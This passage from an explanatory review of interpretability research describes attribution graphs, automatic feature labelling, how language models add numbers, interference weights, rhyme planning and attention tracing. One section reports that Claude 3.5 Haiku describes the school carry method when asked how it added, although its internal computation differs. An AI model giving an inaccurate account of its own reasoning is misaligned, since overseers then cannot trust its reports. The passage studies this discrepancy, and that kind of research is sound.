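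For the Dallas graph, they could compare their labels with human ones. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. The features to suppress always came from the automatic method, because no human labels existed for those states. Only the features to activate differed:

| Features activated | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 40 |
| Human labels | 38 |
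| Highest influence in the graph | 6 |
| Random | 0 |

The automatic and human labels worked about equally well. Choosing the most influential features worked poorly, even with about 100 of them in each swap. A feature's influence on the answer is therefore a poor guide to steering unless the researcher also knows what the feature represents.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by their causes and effects over a set of related prompts. For each prompt, a feature has one profile that shows how much each input token contributes to its activation, and another that shows how much it raises or lowers the logit of each candidate answer. The method calculates the cosine similarity between two features' input profiles, A, and between their output profiles, C. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two in a harmonic mean:

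S = 2AC / (A + C)

This score is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two features respond to "Dallas" in nearly the same way, with A = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then C is 0 and so is S, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. The method averages the scores over the prompts in which both features appear and uses them to sort the features into groups. The researchers set the number of groups by hand. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of features in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with between 10% and 23% of pairs for three standard clustering methods.

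A language model then describes what activates each group and what the group promotes. A second model tries to predict the group's profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Arora and colleagues tested this step on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. The model's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. Its descriptions of what a group promotes scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. However, the model had an advantage because its descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

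The complete pipeline also found groups that affected the answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. This experiment used neurons as nodes, although the method also works with transcoder features. Normally, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most groups to zero changed little, but a few had clear effects:

- Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma", probably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%.
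- Without the group for the first token of a capital city, the model's top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

The first two results resemble those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where suppressing "Dallas" led to other capitals and suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. But "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so that group cannot fully explain the model's preference for it.

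In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wanted the simplest method that would produce useful labels. They give GPT-5 mini the texts that most activate each feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and ask for a short description. The same model then uses the descriptions to group the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes groups where necessary. They also give it the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has about 585.

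They used two tests to compare the resulting groups with human annotations of 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In the feature test, a language model is given a description of a supernode and has to pick the one feature description out of ten that belongs to it. In the text test, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

| Source of the groups | Feature test | Text test |
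|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably favours the automatic groups, because the pipeline builds them from feature descriptions and the test uses descriptions of the same kind. Human annotators could also have considered a feature's place in the graph, which the pipeline ignores. The difference almost disappears in the text test, which depends less directly on the descriptions.

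Patel and colleagues next tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline missed them, and in the last, the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas, which may have helped it pick out the supernode, so the researchers also tested the supernodes in Gemma. Suppressing them made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

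Low costs also make it possible to search for interesting graphs without a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, looked at ten themselves, and judged two interesting. One is for a passage in which a highway begins to follow "the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams are active, although the passage does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features may reflect the upcoming text.

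The pipeline did much worse on about 200 addition problems. Most of its labels only identified digits and symbols in the prompt or indicated that the model was about to output a number. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had labels describing a step in the arithmetic. Yet the supernodes in a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the feature test. A high score shows that the features in a group belong together, but the group may still be no help in explaining how the model adds.

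## Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition has few enough possible prompts to test them all, whereas nobody can list every text in which a "Texas" feature might be active. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", then recorded its feature activations on every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. Haiku answers all 10,000 correctly, and the 18-layer research model answers 98.6% correctly using similar but less precise features.

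### Operand plots

An operand plot is a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Each of its 10,000 cells shows how active a feature is at the "=" token for that sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had drawn such plots for individual neurons. The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to:

| Pattern in the plot | What the feature detects |
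|---|---|
| One stripe parallel to an axis | The approximate size of one number |
| Parallel stripes ten cells apart | The last digit of one number |
| Separate points in a grid, ten cells apart | The last digits of both numbers |
| One diagonal stripe | The approximate sum (a narrower stripe is more precise) |
| Diagonal stripes ten cells apart | The last digit of the sum |

The plot describes the feature's behaviour completely within this set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had made several mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text. They labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 tended to follow wherever it was active. Its plot showed that it responds to the inputs, a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Most features have no such plot, so similar mistakes in other graphs could easily go unnoticed.

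### The paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 shows parallel paths, one of which computes the last digit. On this path, features for a number ending in 9 activate "add something ending in 9" features. These activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5" features. Ameisen and colleagues call features like "6 plus 9" lookup-table features because each acts like an entry in a memorised addition table.

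Another path estimates the size of the answer. "Add something near 57" features activate a lookup-table feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature then activates a "the sum is near 92" feature. A further path carries size information at moderate precision.

A last digit of 5 alone leaves twenty possible sums, from 5 to 195, and the estimate of 92 alone leaves several nearby numbers. But if the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer is between 88 and 96, and only 95 ends in 5. Both paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. This method doesn't require carrying a 1, because the size path adds the full numbers and so already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

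### Why a sum takes more than one step

A feature that detected the sum directly would make the lookup-table features unnecessary. Ameisen and colleagues show why a single step cannot produce one. Attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" position. A feature that reads this information has the pre-activation

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u(a) comes from the first number, v(b) comes from the second, and c is a constant. For any numbers x, y, z and w, it follows that

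h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)

because both sides contain the same terms in a different order. If the feature is active on x + y and on z + w, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature is also active on x + w or z + y. This is the parallelogram constraint.

A "sum is 5" feature would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. By the constraint, it would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A lookup-table feature such as "6 plus 9" avoids this problem. If it is active on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, it must also be active on 36 + 29 or 16 + 59, both of which also add a 6 and a 9 in the ones place. A later feature can then detect sums ending in 5 by collecting the outputs of "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and the other features for such sums.

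The derivation assumes that attention patterns and normalization are the same for all four sums, which is only approximately true. It also depends on the type of neuron in the model. In models with gated MLP layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. If the residual stream contains the quantity s = a + b, a neuron that computes max(0, s − 4) × (6 − s) is positive for only one whole number, s = 5. A gated model could therefore detect a sum in one step where a transcoder with ordinary features would need two, and the lookup-table features would then be an artifact of the transcoder rather than part of the model's computation.

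### Suppressing one path at a time

If the paths are separate in Haiku itself, disrupting one should leave the other working. Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the rest of the size path but left the last-digit path mostly intact.

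The effects on the answer were less tidy:

| Features reversed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 plus 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the 98, because its apparent explanation doesn't hold when the 9 is removed instead of the 6. On that explanation, removing the 6 would make the model add 9 to itself, get 18 and write the 8, while the size path supplies the first digit. Removing the 9 should then leave 6 + 6 = 12 and give 92, but the model answers 91.

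The answer 91 contradicts this simple rule for the last digit, but it is consistent with the paths being separate. Both wrong answers start with 9 and are within 4 of the correct one, as expected if the size path still works. It is unclear how the model chooses a last digit when part of the last-digit path is missing. Reversing the features, instead of only removing them, may also affect the choice.

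### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum and then asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They computed a graph for the answer in this longer prompt and found the same kinds of features as before, including lookup tables and approximate sums.

The explanation is partly right, because "6 plus 9" features take part. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1, and the explanation leaves out the size path. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately developed its way of adding because it produced correct predictions.

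An attribution graph is incomplete, so the absence of a carry step is weaker evidence than the presence of a size path. The interventions strengthen the case by showing that the size path, which the explanation leaves out, affects the answer.

### The same features outside arithmetic

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active on texts with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. They also found it active on a column of rising costs and on academic citations.

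One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The numbers added end in 9 and 6, as in the original problem. The graph includes features from the arithmetic prompts and others for journals founded around 1960 or in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the lookup table than the earlier 98, because the researchers chose the replacement and the new digit follows from its label.

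A sum can also be an intermediate step. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the "4 plus 5" features promote 9 as the answer, but they also combine with features for the type of expression to activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a text calls for addition and which numbers to add.

### Virtual weights

The graph for 36 + 59 has no node for the "7 plus 8" feature because that feature is inactive on this prompt. The model might use some of the same later features to produce the last digit of 47 + 28, which is also 5, but the graph cannot show this overlap because it explains only one prediction. A global circuit would describe how features interact on any prompt.

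Features chosen from one prompt can also be narrower than they appear. For example, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a greater-than feature that is specific to start years close to 11.

To describe connections globally, Ameisen and colleagues use virtual weights that count only the direct route through the residual stream. For a CLT feature s and a later feature t at the same token position, the virtual weight is

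V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

where the sum covers the decoder vectors that s writes before t reads the stream. V is the same on every prompt because it leaves out normalization and the routes through attention heads.

### Interference

As with the GPT-2 transcoders, two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Many such weights are by-products of superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream represents three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and three later features each read one of those directions. Each intended connection has a weight of 1. But the dot product of two different directions is −0.5, so there are also six connections with a weight of −0.5 that serve no purpose. The same interference occurs in a real model, where millions of features share a few thousand dimensions.

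*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and says the main reason to study attribution graphs is to avoid them. A graph for one prompt has nodes only for active features, so it omits connections from inactive ones.

Large virtual weights are not always useful. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes names of games lead to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights of 1,000 features using about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile connected features that never fired together, though some of those pairs might in a larger sample.

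Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer that can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes a different token, "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh the one from this weight.

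### Weighting connections by use

One remedy is to measure how much a connection contributes on real text. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA = E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)] × V(s→t)

Here a_s and a_t are the two activations, E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Pairs that never fire together get a score of zero. However, ERA treats all activations of the target alike, and weak activations are often unrelated to the feature's main meaning. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives strong ones more influence:

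TWERA = (E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]) × V(s→t)

Take an imaginary target that is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 4 on ten of them and 0.5 on the other 40. Five sources connect to it:

| When the source is active | Source activation | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never with the target | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| On the target's 10 strong tokens | 3 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
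| On the target's 40 weak tokens | 3 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| On all 50 tokens | 30 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| Only when it keeps the target off | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove the first source, which has the largest positive weight but no effect. ERA ranks the third source above the second because the third is active more often, and TWERA reverses that order.

The last two rows show what the measures distort. The fourth source has a tiny weight but gets the highest score on both measures because its activation is large. Its contribution is real, but the ranking depends more on activations than on the connections between features. The fifth source scores zero, like the useless first one, even though it strongly inhibits the target.

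Ameisen and colleagues found both problems with TWERA in practice. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA made them much easier to interpret, but TWERA also gave high scores to many extremely small virtual weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that TWERA is less reliable as a weight-based method because its scores also depend on the choice of text.

### Global circuits for addition and beyond

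For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could avoid most interference without these corrections. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. This removed connections to features for games, languages and other unrelated subjects. Two arithmetic features may still never be active together, but their operand plots show this immediately.

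Most of the remaining connections make sense. Features for individual numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. For instance, "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Many features also raise the logits of suitable answers directly, as "6 plus 9" does for numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers.

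Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections difficult to understand. There were some exceptions, such as a general "harmful requests" feature in Haiku that receives input from features for specific kinds of harm. Few subjects have a complete list of inputs, so an analyst cannot easily decide which features to keep or check what each one does. Virtual weights also omit everything that passes through attention. Including it would require weights for every attention head and for combinations of heads, as well as an explanation of where each head attends.

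Removing interference may not leave a readable circuit either. Turner and colleagues expanded their tiny model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of original parameters.

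A stricter selection might work better. Turner and colleagues estimate from a sample that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit to the model's predictions, although getting 99% takes 13.6% of the weights. They suspect that a readable global circuit will require a better set of features as well as better filters.

### Heuristics or a clock

The addition features resemble neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B and three other open models. Many of those neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and promote answers that fit it. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic performance, and 91% of these matched at least one simple pattern. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Nikankin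 and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a method closer to an algorithm. It found that three open models represent a number by its size and by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5.

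They tested this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced the activations for one of the numbers with values calculated from the circles and that number's size. This restored up to 7.2 logits of support for the correct answer, compared with 8.3 for the original activations. MLP layers 14 to 18 appear to build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B.

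*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats these as opposing views, and they do conflict over whether one coherent procedure accounts for most of the answer, but many of their findings are compatible. For example, "the sum ends in 5" is both a heuristic and a position on the circle with period 10. The parallelogram constraint means that combining two numbers requires an intermediate step, and lookup-table features could be the step missing from the clock account. Nobody has shown this in a single model, since the evidence for lookup tables comes from Anthropic's models and the most detailed evidence for the clock comes from GPT-J.

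*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) brings the two accounts closer together. It identifies a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts the result to February.

The clock still does not fully describe Haiku's features, because some important ones respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern that circles do not capture well. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their less important features may be artefacts of using separate features to describe a circular representation. The addition graph supports the claim that Haiku combines several partial results, but it does not settle whether lookup tables or circles describe them more naturally.

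## Choosing a rhyme in advance

The addition features help predict the next token. Rhyming involves more than the next token, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it. A model could write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected improvisation, but when they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features active at the newline token, before the second line begins.

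In the graph, features at the word "it" activate features for the sound of the rhyme, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. They made this change at one token position at a time, and only the change at the newline affected the final word.

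In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow makes "green" fit. After a first line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would fit. Both lines count as successes, so the 70% measures how often the line ended with the injected word, whether or not the rest of the line led up to it.

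### What counts as planning

The couplet involves three claims: a feature for the future word is active early, it causes the model to write that word, and it shapes the text in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, builds a definition from the second and third. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future token or concept that meets two conditions:

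- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that token or concept, at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and an "Austin" feature is already active at "Texas". If removing the feature stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

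Early activity alone satisfies neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen showed this by having models continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the animal from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probes did well at almost every layer, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models they tested switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

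The same caution applies to newer evidence from Anthropic, whose natural language autoencoders translate activations into readable text. On one couplet, the translations show Claude Opus 4.6 preparing to end with "rabbit". Without an intervention, this evidence supports only the first claim.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. They also measured the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter model, for which they had no transcoders.

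The simplest tasks require a model to choose a small word that depends on a later one. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because the answer is 1. A third task uses the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

Of the 458 descriptions in the first task, only 105 call for "an", so a model that ignores the coming noun can do well by always choosing "a". The rarer answer is therefore the informative one:

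| Parameters | When "an" is correct | When "is" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chooses "a" | Fails |
| 4 billion | Sometimes right | Right slightly less than half the time |
| 8 billion | Right more often | Always right |
| 14 billion | Right more than 80% of the time | Always right |

The small models could subtract, but they did not use the result to choose the verb. Even after the wrong verb, they gave the correct number, producing text like "there are 1 dog".

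Larger size helped more on some tasks than on others. On the Spanish task, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. The researchers found few planning features for this task, and changing the ones they found had little effect.

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, "accountant" features are active at "is", before the model has written the article. They activate features that promote "an". To check this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected features at the final position that promote the planned word or often activate on texts containing it. Setting these features to zero made correct answers less likely, and multiplying them by five made the right article more likely where the model had failed. Both effects occurred almost entirely on "an" examples. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

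The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. They seem to have much of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, as a side effect of similar vectors. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only direct effects. The results were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features such as "say an".

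*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) supports the same conclusion without transcoders. At the position where a model chooses the article, it identifies a direction that encodes the predicted sound of the next word. At its most effective, steering along this direction changed the choice between "a" and "an" in roughly 84% to 90% of held-out examples in all three models tested.

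These results support all three claims, but only over a distance of one word. The "rabbit" couplet requires a plan that lasts a whole line.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

For the longer task, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The graphs of the larger models show a different process from Haiku's. These models start the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of the line, features for "almost at the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy over features for the rhyming sound, which promote words that fit.

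Interventions support this account. Activating the near-end features early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing them reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets where the models had previously succeeded.

The researchers then tested the two conditions on the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They suppressed the original features and injected those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

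Steering also changed the words in between, by more than random sampling did in these two models. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model finish each. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. The new wording apparently suited the new rhyme no better than the original did, so they found little evidence of backward planning.

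A few couplets showed something closer to choosing a rhyme in advance. In one graph, a "night" feature is active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the openings of children's stories, larger models built a suitable phrase around the feature's word more often than smaller ones did. But only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, were coherent and adapted the context to it.

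Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward planning. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies it anyway, so the mistake doesn't prevent the model from predicting "accountant" next.

### Does the line lead to the rhyme?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model with the average difference in activations between first lines from two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". Steering changed one line by Gemma 2 9B from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

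To test the words between the first line and the final rhyme word, Maar and colleagues removed the first line, the steering and the last word, then asked the model to finish what remained. All the models produced a word in the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from models with 1 billion parameters.

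The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen's version leaves the steering on, which could supply the rhyme by itself and hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues' version removes both the first line and the steering, so only the wording can favour a rhyme. This probably makes it more sensitive, but a line can pass because of a single late word, such as "golden", which suggests "light". In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they mattered mostly towards the end of the line. The evidence therefore supports some shaping of the text, but not necessarily a plan that governs the whole line.

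Steering at the last word of the first line may change only which word the model has to rhyme with, which would alter the second line even if the model had chosen nothing in advance. The rhyme features in Qwen-3 have the same ambiguity. Haiku's "rabbit" features are better evidence of a choice, because the prompt does not contain the word "rabbit".

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the last word with the newline in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. They then replaced the newline's activations with those from a line with a different ending. At the best layer, this redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, but almost never in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. All three models therefore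 have the information at the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B appears to depend on it. The 63% estimate comes from just five pairs of prompts, although Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

### From a few poems to a whole model

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. The "rabbit" couplet is strong evidence that Haiku does not always improvise, since one clear exception is enough to establish this, but it cannot show how often the model plans.

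The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised. The injections in 25 random poems do not settle this, because they gave the model plans it may not have made itself. Their 70% success rate shows only that Haiku can usually act on a planned word once it has one.

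The result doesn't necessarily hold for other models either. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it removed the planned word and changed both the next token and at least one later token. No feature met these criteria, and the features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step.

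Yet the same model met these criteria on some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, a feature for the "1" that specifies this item was active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket and leave out the sorting rule. Whether Gemma 2 2B plans or improvises therefore depends on the task.

Repeating only part of an experiment can also mislead. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that steering in two small open models worked at a single token position, as in Haiku, and initially presented this as a replication of the planning site. A July 2026 correction clarified that the position was the last token before the rhyme, where a feature can promote a word without any planning.

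In the follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the models wrote the whole line after an injection at the newline. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with the injected word, but the rhyme did not reliably shift towards it. Jacopin had picked features by the words they promote instead of tracing them in a graph, so the experiment could have missed the features that carry a plan. But replacing all of the newline's activations, which requires no choice of features, also did not reliably change the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

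## Two questions whose deciding step is missing from the graph

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, which keeps its edges linear, and includes only features that are active on the prompt. These restrictions matter little when the important part of the computation happens in active MLP features, as it mostly did for the addition problem. But some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers depend on where an attention head attends or on a feature that stays off, and the graph for such an answer omits the step that decided it.

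### How the model picks option B

The simplest example is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features at the first "Sally" have direct edges to the "Sally" logit, so an analyst learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. An induction head probably matched the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this step. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here, since earlier work had already explained this kind of matching in two-layer models.

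A researcher can guess what is missing in the induction case, but that is much harder for a multiple-choice question. One prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer mainly to the letter itself and to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. If the model had picked A by mistake, the graph could have looked much the same with A in place of B.

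By investigating the prompt separately, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers proposed a mechanism, much of it conjecture:

1. Attention copies the letter B to the token "1945".
2. The "correct answer" features become active there.
3. At the end of the prompt, a head's query matches these features, so the head attends to "1945" and copies the letter.
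4. The copied letter leads later heads to attend to the "B" token.

The third step takes place in the QK circuit, so the researchers could not confirm it from the graph. They also mention that the model may instead mark each letter and its option with a shared vector and use that vector to attend directly to the "B".

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, an attention head computes a score for each pair of positions:

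score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side), and x_k is the residual stream at the position it might attend to (the key side). The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays the same. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features. Suppose feature i has activation a_i on the query side, feature j has activation a′_j on the key side, and v_i and v_j are their directions. Then

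score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + remaining terms

The remaining terms contain a constant bias or the error that the features fail to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

In an invented example, a head at the end of the prompt can attend to any of the three options. On the query side, an "about to answer a multiple-choice question" feature has activation 2. On the key side, a "correct answer" feature has activation 2 at option B and 0 elsewhere, and a "listed option" feature has activation 1 at all three.

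| Query side | Key side | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to answer | Correct answer | 2 × 2 × 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bias | Correct answer | 2 × 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| About to answer | Listed option | 2 × 1 × 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 96% for B and 2% for each of the others. Without the "correct answer" feature, each option would get a third.

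The third pair raises all three scores equally, so it has no effect on the attention pattern. This shows a limit of the method, which explains individual scores, while the pattern depends on how the scores compare. To understand why a head attends to one position, an analyst may have to find what lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, but they still look for important inhibitory pairs by hand. Many models also adjust queries and keys according to their position in the text, and the residual stream doesn't contain this information.

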